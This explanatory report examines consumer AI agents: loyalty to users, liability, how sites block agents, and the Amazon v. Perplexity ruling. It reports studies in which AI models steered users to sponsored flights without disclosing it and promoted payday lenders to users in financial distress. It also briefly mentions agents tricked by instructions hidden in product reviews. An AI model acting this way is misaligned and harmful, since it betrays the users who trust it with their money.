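DoNotPay was an early consumer agent, best known, according to Gizmodo, for helping people cancel subscriptions and fight parking tickets. It also sold itself as "the world's first robot lawyer" and told customers on its website that it had their best interests at heart. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, alleges that the company never tested whether its legal features worked like a lawyer and employed no lawyers to check them. Someone who wanted to sue over an assault could enter only a short phrase about it, which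 the service turned into a half-page demand letter. The website also displayed praise that seemed to come from the Los Angeles Times but came from a high-school student's article on the paper's site for young people.

In January 2025 the FTC finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop comparing its service to a lawyer unless it has evidence. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Its subscription had cost $36 every two months, so the payment equals one year's fees from about 900 customers. Other consumer agents still make the kind of claim that the order would require DoNotPay to support with evidence, such as Claimable's success rate for insurance appeals.

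### The case for agent advocates

The cases show how a service that claims to help consumers can let them down. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that the largest technology companies would do more damage, because their general-purpose agents would stand between users and almost everything they do online. They use "platform agent" for an agent that a platform company controls and designs for its own benefit, and "agent advocate" for one that represents only its user, as a lawyer represents a client.

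Agents built by platforms such as Google, Amazon and Meta are expected to become the norm, because these companies already have the users, data and money to develop them and need a return on their AI spending. Such an agent could favour its maker's products or those of advertisers. Today a suspicious shopper can compare several websites. Someone who leaves all their shopping to an agent loses that habit, and after a few years the agent has so much information about its user that switching to another means starting again.

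An advocate could run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, which would keep personal data away from its maker. Kapoor and colleagues want open models that anybody can download and run, so that small companies could build advocates without depending on a rival's technology. They also want agents to carry credentials that identify who is responsible for them, and they want regulators to stop platforms from blocking advocates.

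Using an open model does not by itself ensure that an agent serves the consumer. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated the flight experiment on ten open models, which recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time. But the user, or a company the user trusts, can write an open model's instructions and leave the sponsors out.

Kapoor and colleagues accept several objections. Platform agents may be more convenient, and many people will probably choose them even if advocates exist. Nobody can reliably make an agent follow its user's wishes. Earlier attempts to reduce the platforms' control of the internet have often failed. A company that starts by building advocates faces the same temptation to earn money elsewhere, so it may change course later.

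The last objection seems the most serious, because an advocate would know as much about its user as a platform agent does, and a new owner could make money from years of private information. Running the agent on the user's own device would help, but Kapoor and colleagues think the most capable agents will need more computing power than such devices have for some time. Still, an advocate might develop a conflict of interest later, while the platform agents they expect by default would have one from the start.

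### Who pays for a mistake?

Owens and Law describe a viral video in which an AI assistant haggles over bread that its user hopes to get for $5 and ends up with a $400 loaf. If the assistant had paid with the user's card, the user would probably have depended on the baker's goodwill for a refund.

Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can make a contract for the person using it. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* explains that if an agent negotiates a subscription price, the deal binds the customer as if they had negotiated it themselves. The Act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a company's software, such as typing 11 instead of 1, if the software gave them no chance to correct it. That provision doesn't clearly cover a mistake by the customer's own agent.

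Payment rules mainly protect people against charges they didn't authorise. In the United States, a credit-card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, but use isn't unauthorised if the person who made the payment had the cardholder's permission or seemed to. The rule for debit cards and bank transfers is stricter. If a consumer gives someone access to an account and that person goes beyond what the consumer allowed, the consumer bears the whole loss until they tell the bank to stop honouring that person's payments. Both rules were written for human helpers. If they were applied to software agents, the user would have to pay for the $400 loaf.

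European rules lead to much the same result. A bank must refund a payment its customer didn't consent to, and the customer generally loses no more than €50 unless grossly negligent. A customer who approves a purchase on their phone has consented to it, even if the agent picked the wrong washing machine. But European law also lets consumers return most things they buy online within 14 days. Tickets and hotel bookings for fixed dates are exceptions, so an agent that books the wrong weekend can do more lasting harm than one that orders the wrong appliance. American shoppers mostly depend on the seller's returns policy.

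Neither system has much guidance on what happens when a criminal tricks an agent. If the criminal persuades the agent to reveal card details and then uses them, the criminal made the payment, so the normal fraud protection should apply. If the criminal persuades the agent to send the money itself, the bank can argue that the customer's own software made the payment. It is also unclear whether sharing a bank password with an agent counts as negligence. The answer may depend on whether the bank's terms allow it.

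Payment rules don't help with a wrongful cancellation, because there is no payment to reverse. If an agent mistakenly cancels a phone plan that the carrier no longer sells, the customer can ask the carrier to restore it or claim against the agent's maker. Software companies usually limit their liability in their terms, so the maker may owe no more than a few months' fees. Yet the maker is best able to prevent such mistakes, for instance by having the agent ask the user before any step that can't be undone.

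### A legal duty of loyalty

Human agents already owe their clients loyalty under American common law, and Owens and Law want to extend that duty to AI agents. An estate agent can't represent both the seller, who wants a high price, and the buyer, who wants a low one. Under their proposal, an AI travel agent would have to find the cheapest flight that met the user's requirements, whatever an airline had offered the agent's maker. They expect companies to object that AI is too complex to meet this standard, and reply that a company shouldn't release an agent it can't make act in good faith.

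Wu and colleagues tested something close to this duty by telling the models to act only in the customer's interest. Many models then recommended fewer sponsored flights, though few stopped altogether. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended them more, in many cases over 90% of the time. So a company couldn't safely rely on an instruction alone to comply. It could do better by never telling the model who the sponsors are.

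The law would also need to stop companies from using small print to escape the duty. Clients of human agents can usually consent to their agent's conflicts of interest, and companies could ask for the same consent in their terms of service. Unrollme's users lost their private lawsuit because they had accepted a policy that few of them are likely to have read. Consumer Reports suggests putting the duty on the company that provides the agent, which makes sense because a company can pay damages.

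### Disclosing who pays

A disclosure rule would be easier to write, and it would have covered much of the behaviour in the flight study. Across all models, about two-thirds of the answers that mentioned a sponsored flight didn't disclose the sponsorship. Showing each payment next to the recommendation would at least let users know when to look elsewhere.

Users can do something similar without a law. Maier and colleagues found that asking for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation cut the rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% in the ten open models. In two older OpenAI models it fell from 53% to zero.

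But a table only helps a user who reads it. An agent that buys without asking shows nothing until the purchase is over, and reviewing everything beforehand would leave the user with much of the work the agent was meant to save. Disclosure also does little for people in financial trouble. When the researchers told those two OpenAI models to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high cost, the models did so in all 200 trials in which a user described financial distress. Someone who needs money urgently may take the loan even if the agent discloses the sponsor, so a ban on paid promotion would protect them better.

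### Making the user the customer

A company that charges users for an agent has less need of other income, but it may still mislead them. Honey and Unrollme were free to users and earned money from merchants and data buyers. DoNotPay charged a subscription, but the FTC alleged that it misled people about what they were buying.

Charging a subscription also creates a conflict of interest. Once Rowan has dealt with a user's forgotten subscriptions, a loyal agent might have to suggest cancelling Rowan too. Rocket Money, like a streaming service, would lose money each time a user agreed. Customers sued DoNotPay in 2023, alleging that it hadn't adequately disclosed the terms of its own automatically renewing subscriptions.

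Charging users has a further cost, since people with little money would be more likely to end up with the free, sponsored agents.

### Testing agents from outside

In a Consumer Reports (2026) survey of 4,073 American adults, fewer than 9% said they would completely trust AI with any of the financial tasks it asked about. Independent tests could show people which agents deserve more trust, and regulators would need such tests to enforce a duty of loyalty or a disclosure rule. Consumer Reports' *Building Consumer Agency* calls for research into whether agents put their users' interests first.

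Reliable tests are hard to run. Maier and colleagues tried to repeat the flight study from its published description and made three mistakes that each changed a result by tens of percentage points. In one case, they gave the AI model grading the answers too little room to finish its reasoning, so sponsored recommendations seemed to occur 4.7% of the time, when the original study implied about 65%. Results also go out of date. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight about 71% of the time in the original study and 45% in the repeat, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model in between.

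Some products may also behave better when they detect a test. According to the creators' complaint, Honey was designed to respect other people's referral links when a browser seemed to belong to someone checking up on it. The alleged signs included a new account, few reward points and past visits to the websites of the networks that police referrals. PayPal says the code predated its purchase of Honey, affected less than 0.1% of traffic and is now switched off. Testers of consumer agents would still be wise to use accounts with a long, ordinary shopping history. They would also be wise to test the finished product, because testing only the underlying model would miss the company's instructions to its agent.

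## How do companies keep agents out, and what reasons do they give?

Even a loyal agent can't cancel or compare if the company refuses to deal with it. A company can forbid agents in its contract, block them with software, close the accounts of customers who use them, or hang up when agents call. Companies give reasons ranging from fraud to lost advertising, and several of these are much stronger against agents that shop than against agents that cancel.

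### What the contracts ban

Terms of service are a site's contract with its users, who often accept it just by using the site. Amazon's terms are unusually detailed about AI. Its *Conditions of Use* (2025) defines an agent as "any software or service that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous ..." for someone else. Every agent must identify itself at all times and answer truthfully when asked whether it is human. It may not imitate the speed or pattern of a person's typing or complete tests meant to tell people from computers. It must stay away if Amazon asks, and Amazon may limit any agent's access at its "sole discretion".

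PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026) reports that Amazon kept these rules when it revised the document on 14 August 2026. The rules do not ban agents outright, but another clause does not allow customers "any collection and use of any product listings, descriptions, or prices", so an agent that follows the rules for agents could still break the contract by comparing prices.

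eBay is stricter. Since 20 February 2026 it has forbidden "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots, or any end-to-end flow" that tries to place orders without human review, unless eBay gives permission first. (An LLM is a large language model, the technology behind AI chatbots.) Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI "Buy For Me" Agents*, compares the old and new wording. The old version already banned "automated means", so the change mostly removes doubt. An agent that asked its user to approve each order would probably still need eBay's permission, because it would still be an automated means of using the site.

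Netflix's *Terms of Use* forbid subscribers to use "any robot, spider, scraper or other automated means" to access the service. The ban doesn't mention AI agents, but Netflix tells people to cancel on their account page, so a browser agent that clicked the button for them would seem to break the contract. Netflix also tells account owners not to reveal their login details to anyone, which rules out giving a password to a cancellation service.

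On 18 August 2026, the American phone company T-Mobile replaced its 2013 website terms and added "artificial intelligence tool" to the list of things customers may not use to access or copy the site's content. Too Long Didn't Read's *Terms of Use* (2026), a guide to changes in the contract, points out that pulling T-Mobile's prices into software to compare plans is now clearly against the rules. The same sentence of the terms bans access by "any manual process", which literally forbids customers to read the page. T-Mobile presumably doesn't intend that, but wording this broad lets a company choose whom to enforce it against.

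Nine months earlier, in November 2025, T-Mobile had taken the other side when it introduced Easy Switch, a tool in its app that asked AT&T and Verizon customers to log in to their accounts and used their details to recommend a T-Mobile plan. AT&T blocked the tool and sued. T-Mobile accused AT&T of stifling customers' ability to compare rates, according to PhoneArena's *AT&T, T-Mobile, and Verizon customers more willing than before to cancel service*.

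More companies will probably ban AI agents explicitly in their terms. In August 2026 an appeals court overturned an order that had kept the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent off Amazon (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). In response, the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) advised retailers to prohibit automated agents explicitly and to make sure customers clearly consent to the terms.

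### Robots.txt, bot detection and account bans

Like a contract, robots.txt doesn't physically stop anyone. It is a file in which a website gives instructions to automated visitors such as search engines, and it works only if they obey it. Modern Retail's *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website* (2025) reports that eBay added a "Robot & Agent Policy" to its file in December 2025. The file blocks companies including Perplexity and Anthropic, according to EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision*. CX Network reports that on its shopping-cart pages, eBay refuses every automated agent except Google's shopping bot.

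Robots.txt sets rules for bots by name, so a site can admit one company's bot and refuse another's. The file doesn't show whether a customer asked for the visit.

Anti-bot measures detect and block automated visitors without relying on their cooperation. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, list the usual signals: the name a visitor's browser gives, the reputation of its internet address, signs that the browser is running without a screen, and pages requested faster than a person could read them. The site can then let the visitor in, turn it away or set a test. These signals worked well against simple scripts but work less well against browser agents, which may use the customer's own browser and move through pages much as the customer would.

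Many sites therefore also use human-verification tests. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, offers its test, Turnstile, free to any site, so even a small subscription business can use one. These tests check whether a person is present, so they treat an agent with the customer's permission the same as a thief's script. The agent then has to get its user to complete the test.

Companies can deter customers from using agents by threatening to ban their accounts. In 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, threatened to ban any users who experimented with automated access to the social network, according to Pattison and colleagues. How well the threat works depends on how much the customer values the account. Netflix can terminate the service of anyone who breaks its terms, but that is unlikely to deter a customer who is using an agent to cancel. Losing an Amazon account could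 mean losing a household's main shop, and Amazon reserves the right to close accounts at its sole discretion, according to ConductAtlas' *Amazon Conditions of Use* (2026).

A customer who lost an Amazon account this way would also struggle to set a legal precedent. Since 14 August 2026, Amazon has sent most new disputes to private arbitration, one customer at a time, after 60 days of negotiation. PPC Land notes that an arbitrator's decision in one case doesn't bind later ones. Customers can still use small claims court.

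A company can refuse an agent on the phone without any technology. An employee who suspects that the caller is software can ask, and an honest agent has to admit it. The employee can then end the call or insist on speaking to the account holder. The company has a fair reason to do this if it can't tell who sent the agent. But a company that uses software on its own side, as Bloomberg did when it made subscribers cancel through a chatbot, can't easily argue that cancelling requires two people.

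### What an agent tells a site about itself

Agent identification is meant to help sites tell customers' agents from other bots. The simplest method is a label in the line of text that a browser sends with every page request to identify itself. Amazon requires agents to include "Agent/" and their name in that line. Google calls its own user-directed browsing software Google-Agent and added it to its public list of crawlers in March 2026.

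A scraper could, however, falsely call itself Google-Agent. Cloudflare has been promoting cryptographic signatures instead. The agent's maker keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the site checks the signature against the public key. A scraper without the secret key can't produce a valid signature.

A signature shows which company's agent is visiting, but not whether a particular customer sent it or what that customer allowed. The site also needs a record of the customer's permission. Pattison and colleagues suggest building on OAuth, the system people already use to connect one app to another without sharing their password. A streaming service could ask its subscriber to approve an agent for cancelling only, then give the agent a digital pass that allows nothing else. But the service would have to build this, and doing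 so would make it easier for subscribers to leave.

Identification also makes an agent easy to block, because a site can refuse a named agent with one line of instructions. Amazon requires agents to identify themselves but can still refuse them for any reason. An agent's maker must therefore either break Amazon's contract by concealing the agent or make it easy for Amazon to exclude it. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised its agent, Comet, as an ordinary Chrome browser.

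Pattison and colleagues argue that agents should identify themselves and that companies should disclose which agents they block and why. At present, a company can slow down or refuse an agent without telling anyone. If an agent reports that a cancellation page wouldn't load, its user can't tell whether the site was down, the agent made a mistake or the company blocked it, and so doesn't know whether to try again, change agents or complain.

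They would also let agents stay anonymous where people can. Someone reading a shop's public prices doesn't have to give a name, so an agent doing the same could show that a real person had authorised it without saying who. Otherwise, people would give up some privacy by using an agent.

### Agents that shops invite

Some shops have chosen to sell to agents rather than fight them. Walmart and Target have tested ways to work with other companies' AI shopping tools while keeping their own role in the sale, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*.

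A shared checkout protocol is one way to do this. It is a standard set of messages that lets an agent ask a shop for a price, send a delivery address, pay and receive a confirmation without navigating web pages. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published one in September 2025. Its first version let an agent start, change or complete a checkout, or abandon it before paying, and left returns and customer service to the merchant.

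That covers buying a kettle, but if the kettle leaks, the agent has to go back to the shop's website or phone line, where the shop may refuse it. The messages also don't help with a subscription bought years ago or a charge the customer disputes. An engineer could easily add "cancel" and "return" messages, but each merchant would have to decide to accept them, and companies have less reason to admit an agent that is cancelling than one that is buying. Voluntary protocols are therefore likely to work well for purchases and much less reliably for everything afterwards.

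### Fraud and account security

Security is the reason companies mention most readily. eBay said its rules "help keep interactions predictable and safe" and protect buyers and sellers.

Fraud is a serious concern because a logged-in account may contain a saved card, a home address and years of orders. If software with the right password buys $500 of gift cards, the shop can't easily tell whether the customer told an agent to buy them, a thief did it, or a criminal tricked the agent with instructions hidden in a product review. A stronger password wouldn't have helped in the last case, because nobody stole the password. If the customer then disputes the payment, the shop can lose the gift cards and the money, and have to pay a chargeback fee. Phone companies have even more reason to worry, because a criminal who controls a phone account may be able to take over the number and receive the codes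 that protect the customer's bank account.

There is little public evidence of how often customers' agents cause such losses. Perplexity told the appeals court that Comet had operated on Amazon for eight months and that Amazon had not shown any lost sales, drop in traffic or dissatisfied customers. Perplexity had an interest in saying so, and fraud might not show up in those measures. Still, Amazon has the sales and complaint records and had good reason to produce evidence of harm if it found any.

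The risk also differs by task. A company could let an agent look at an order but ask the customer to approve any payment on their own phone. It could let an agent cancel a streaming subscription without showing it the saved card. Concern about gift cards doesn't justify blocking agents from canceling subscriptions.

### Server load

Each visit uses some of a site's computing power, and agents can use a lot. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. If agents made up 5% of a shop's visits at that rate, total traffic would nearly double, and the shop would pay for the extra traffic whether or not the agents bought anything.

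However, most AI traffic in 2025 came from bots other than consumer agents. On sites that use Cloudflare, scrapers collecting training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic as agents acting for users. At that peak, blocking every user's agent would have removed only about 3% of the combined traffic from scrapers and agents. Consumer agents have become more popular since then, so their share has probably grown, but it would still make sense for a site worried about load to start with the scrapers.

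AT&T told the court that "high unanticipated traffic" from Easy Switch could force it to pay for more servers, though PhoneArena suggested this might be exaggerated. Someone comparing phone plans needs to look at their own account perhaps once, so the tool would have needed an enormous number of users to strain AT&T's systems. Comparing prices across hundreds of products can take many page requests, but cancelling takes only a handful, about as many as the customer would have made. A limit on the number of pages each agent may request would deal with heavy users without shutting out the rest.

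Agents can also add to people's workload. In March 2026 an AI agent called TomWikiAssist began editing and writing Wikipedia articles, and the volunteers who check such work banned it. Hundreds of similar agents could overwhelm those volunteers. Companies that employ staff to answer complaints could make the same argument, and ombudsmen who receive 200-page submissions already do.

### Privacy and blame for mistakes

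An account often contains other people's information. A family phone plan shows everyone's lines and what each person still owes on their handset. The account holder can agree to share their own details, but a spouse or teenager on the plan may not have agreed. The company may also worry about who receives the information. Easy Switch belonged to T-Mobile, and AT&T claimed that its competitor was harvesting valuable customer data.

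T-Mobile replied that AT&T's customers had signed in to their own accounts, and that T-Mobile received nothing until the information had appeared on the customer's phone. That answers the charge that T-Mobile broke in, but not the worry about what it might do with the data later. Unrollme's users also gave access willingly, but they did not expect the company to sell information from their receipts.

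A court sided with AT&T and barred T-Mobile's original tool, as Fierce Network's *AT&T wins court order against T-Mobile's "Easy Switch" app* reports. Customers now upload a bill instead, according to Broadband Breakfast's *After Losing Restraining Order Fight, T-Mobile Expands Online Switching Tool*. A phone bill usually lists the plan, the lines and the charges, so T-Mobile still learns much of what it wanted to know. Customers have more control over what they share, but they have to find and upload the bill themselves, which brings back some of the work the tool had removed.

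Companies also fear taking the blame for an agent's errors. If an agent orders the wrong size or quotes an old price, the buyer is likely to complain to the shop, which has to pay for the return and may get a bad review. Some of the best evidence for this concern comes from complaints about Amazon's own agent, Buy For Me. In Amazon's test, the feature showed products from other merchants' websites in Amazon's app and bought them for the customer. According to Morton, small businesses complained that Amazon had used their listings without consent and caused problems with prices, deliveries and buyers' trust.

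A shop could reduce this problem by giving agents accurate prices directly, as a checkout protocol does. If companies sent a confirmation email and gave customers a few days to change their minds, customers could undo most mistaken cancellations at little cost.

### Lost advertising

Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025. Its advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $19.8 billion, 26% more than a year earlier. Much of that money depends on shoppers seeing sponsored products as they browse. Agents "don't have eyeballs", as Perplexity put it, and one that goes straight to the best match doesn't respond to sponsored products as a shopper would.

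Lost advertising income is a stronger reason for a free news site to block agents than for a shop, because advertising pays for services that people would otherwise have to buy. If most readers sent agents, the site could lose the income that pays its journalists and publish less as a result. Pattison and colleagues reply that people may already use ad blockers, and that an agent is another way for users to choose how they view a page. They also expect agents to make small payments practical, since an agent could instantly decide whether an article is worth five cents. It isn't clear that such payments would replace the lost advertising quickly enough for small publishers.

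Part of what a shop loses when customers use agents is what those customers gain. People ask an agent to compare prices because they want the best product for their money, regardless of which sellers paid to appear at the top of the results. Amazon might recover the lost revenue by charging sellers higher fees, which could raise prices, so shoppers might not keep the whole saving. None of this applies to an agent that visits only to cancel.

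### Ownership and pretext

Companies can also argue that they don't need any of these reasons, because they built the site and pay for it, and so may decide who uses it. A cinema can stop customers from lending their season tickets to friends, and Netflix similarly limits account sharing. Pattison and colleagues reply that the cinema loses a possible customer when someone borrows a ticket, whereas an AI agent would never have bought one. They compare agents to screen readers, which read pages aloud for blind people and which the law has long protected, and argue that a site open to a customer should usually be open to the software the customer chooses.

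Site owners can answer that a screen reader, unlike an agent, doesn't decide what to buy, and that a company can't know how an agent it has never examined will behave. A company can reasonably distinguish between agents it has tested and agents it hasn't.

That makes it hard to tell a real security policy from a pretext for protecting a company's own agent. Amazon has blocked dozens of outside agents, including ChatGPT, while developing its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which it credits with nearly $12 billion in additional annualised sales in 2025. It has also sent its Buy For Me agent to shops that never asked for it. Amazon can correct Rufus when it makes a mistake and can't correct ChatGPT, so treating them differently doesn't prove bad faith. But Amazon would profit from excluding rivals even if they were perfectly safe, so its word alone isn't enough to show that safety is the reason.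 eBay's exception for Google's bot at least shows that eBay doesn't consider all automated access to its shopping cart too dangerous.

Pattison and colleagues would let companies restrict agents only in proportion to concrete risks, which would rule out blocking them just to keep customers or defeat competitors. Even without such a rule, a company's conduct offers some clues about its motives. A company worried about fraud can state what an agent must do to gain access, and can let agents handle low-risk tasks. A company that offers no way in, gives no explanation and blocks the cancellation page along with the checkout is harder to believe.

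A broad ban by itself is weaker evidence that a company means to block cancellation agents. Netflix forbids all automated access to its service, but the same list of prohibitions covers copying and redistributing its shows, and subscribers can cancel online at any time. The company probably wasn't thinking about cancellation agents. The same ban would do more harm at a company with a cancellation process like the one the FTC describes at Uber, where customers need more help.

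## Can a company use the law to bar its customers' agents?

A company whose technical barriers fail can ask a court to keep an agent out. American companies have often relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law of 1986, because it lets them sue an agent's maker even if the maker never agreed to their terms of service. The law also carries criminal penalties, which make a warning letter harder to ignore. In August 2026, in Amazon's case against Perplexity, a federal appeals court made the law much less useful against one kind of browser agent. The judges' reasoning depended on which computer sent the clicks to Amazon, so the maker of an agent built differently could still lose.

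### What a company has to prove

According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon had to show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer, without authorization or beyond the authorization it had, and obtained information by doing so. The computer had to be "protected", which in practice includes any server connected to the internet. Amazon also had to show that it lost at least $5,000 within a year.

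Under the Act, the $5,000 can include the cost of responding to an intrusion and repairing its effects, and revenue lost through an interruption of service, but not the loss of a subscriber. Still, a company could reach that sum quickly by paying an engineer $100 an hour for 50 hours to investigate and block an agent.

Most disputes are therefore about access and authorization. With consumer agents, it is unclear whether the customer's permission is enough when the company has refused access.

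### Whose permission counts?

Power Ventures ran a website that brought together people's accounts on different social networks. Its users let it into their Facebook accounts, and it used Facebook to send messages promoting itself. Facebook told it to stop and blocked its internet addresses, and Power switched to new ones. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in Facebook v. Power Ventures that Power had broken the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after the warning.

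The judges compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and then goes to the bank with a shotgun. The bank can ban that person even though the friend gave permission. The comparison is a little unfair to Power, because the shotgun gives the bank a good reason for the ban and the ruling didn't require Facebook to have one. The judges also said that breaking a site's terms of use isn't enough by itself to violate the CFAA. Power lost because Facebook had told it directly to stay away.

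The Supreme Court narrowed the law in Van Buren v. United States (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database he was allowed to use. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains, the court held that people exceed their authorization when they enter parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, but not when they look at permitted information for a bad purpose. The justices left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off-limits, or whether it takes a technical barrier such as a password.

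The next year, in hiQ v. LinkedIn, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data is not access "without authorization". hiQ had been copying LinkedIn profiles that anyone could see. Also in 2022, a trial court considered BrandTotal's browser extension, which gathered data about adverts on Meta's sites from people who had installed it. The extension collected only what Meta had already sent to those people's computers, and the judge found that it did not communicate with Meta's servers itself.

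In Meta v. Bright Data (2024), a federal judge in California made a similar distinction in contract law. Bright Data collects and sells information from websites, and Meta argued that this broke the terms of Facebook and Instagram. The judge ruled that the terms did not prohibit Bright Data from collecting public data while logged out, and Meta soon dropped the case.

An agent that compares prices on public pages therefore has a good defence under the CFAA, wherever it runs. An agent that cancels a subscription nearly always has to log in, so its maker must rely on the customer's permission, as Power did. The case law gives cancellation agents less protection than price-comparison agents, even though companies have less reason to exclude cancellation agents.

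### Amazon takes Perplexity to court

Amazon's complaint traces the dispute to November 2024, when Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" tool placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, according to Retail Insight Network. Perplexity itself was therefore using Amazon's site. Comet, the browser that Perplexity released in 2025, instead runs on the user's own computer, as Google Chrome does, and the user logs in to their own Amazon account. An optional AI assistant can then find and buy things on the user's instructions.

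Amazon says it first detected Perplexity's assistant, Comet, in its store in August 2025. On 19 August it put up a barrier to keep Comet out of customers' private accounts, and Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours. Amazon alleges the update was meant to get round the barrier, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September. On 31 October its lawyer told Perplexity to stop using Comet's agents "to covertly intrude" into Amazon's sites (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*).

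Amazon sued a few days later under the CFAA and a similar California law. Its main objection was that Comet carried no label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. The complaint argued that a trespass using "code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called Amazon's legal threat bullying and said it endangered users' freedom to choose an AI assistant.

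Perplexity argued that Amazon was less worried about security than about shoppers seeing fewer adverts. Amazon disputed this and said its concern was a "degraded shopping experience", FindLaw reports.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while the case continues. She thought the question was close but found that Amazon would probably win, because Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Power Ventures had lost an earlier case for much the same reason.

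The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and from creating or taking over Amazon accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained and certify that it had done so, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Chesney refused to suspend the order for the whole appeal but gave Perplexity seven days to ask the Ninth Circuit to do so. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court put the order on hold on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect.

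### The path of a click

The appeal depended on which computers communicate with Amazon's. When a Comet user asks the assistant to find a kettle, for example, the browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, where an AI model chooses the next step, such as clicking on the third kettle. The servers send that instruction back, and the assistant clicks in the browser, which then requests the kettle's page from Amazon.

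Perplexity's servers receive pictures of Amazon's pages and choose every click, but they exchange no messages with Amazon's servers. Perplexity argued that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Amazon argued that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and does the sending and receiving, even if the clicks travel through the user's computer, according to MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025).

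The judges struggled with this at the hearing in June, which Reuters covered in a report carried by Stockopedia. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, and said that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, which the CFAA requires, and said the 1986 law was not written with AI in mind.

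### Why the Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity

On 4 August 2026 the three judges unanimously lifted the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion follows Van Buren in taking "access" to mean entering a computer system. Perplexity had not done so itself, because its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

The judges then considered whether Perplexity had gained access through the assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains unauthorized access, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person, which legally includes a company. The assistant, "however advanced", was a tool, so someone else had to be gaining access, and they decided it was the user. In their view, Perplexity did not gain access by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

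The judges found support in the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule matters in this civil case because the same words of the CFAA define a crime. If Perplexity had broken in, its users might be guilty of helping it, and the judges thought Congress was unlikely to have intended that. The Californian law defines access more broadly, as causing a computer to receive input or process data, but the judges reached the same result because liability still depends on who gained access or caused it.

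Power Ventures was the obvious precedent against Perplexity. In that case, Cooley explains, Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. Ropes & Gray adds that the earlier judges assumed Power had accessed Facebook and focused on authorization. This let the new panel avoid the authorization question, on which Power had lost, because Amazon's refusal of permission didn't matter if Perplexity accessed nothing.

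Calling Comet's assistant a tool doesn't settle who was using it, because the user sets the task and Perplexity's model picks the clicks. The path of the data doesn't settle it either. A criminal who secretly sends commands to someone's laptop has surely accessed whatever the laptop opens, even if every message comes from the victim's address. The important difference is that Comet's users asked for the task. The ruling makes most sense if it rests on both the user's request and the use of the user's computer, and an agent's maker would be unwise to depend on only one of them.

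A court should grant a preliminary injunction only to prevent damage that money can't repair later, and the judges also found Amazon's evidence of such harm weak. They reasoned that if the assistant chose a poor product or missed the best price, users would blame the assistant they had chosen to use. Amazon had offered limited evidence of cybersecurity risks. An injunction would also "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

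The decision is provisional in that it assesses Amazon's chances of winning on the evidence so far. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". But it is the first federal appeals ruling on AI agents and the CFAA, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and trial courts in the western states will have to follow it.

### Who took which side

Perplexity argued in its opening brief that the injunction would let platforms use criminal statutes to block competing technology that their own users had chosen to install, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026). Several civil liberties groups supported Perplexity. In the *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the ACLU and Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute asked the court to reverse the injunction. The institute warns in *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*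 (2026) that Amazon's reading of the law would also discourage journalism and research in the public interest. Reporters and academics use software to collect information from sites whose owners object.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed its own brief supporting Perplexity with partners including Mozilla (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026). Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, so it had a direct interest in whether browser makers are responsible for what their users do.

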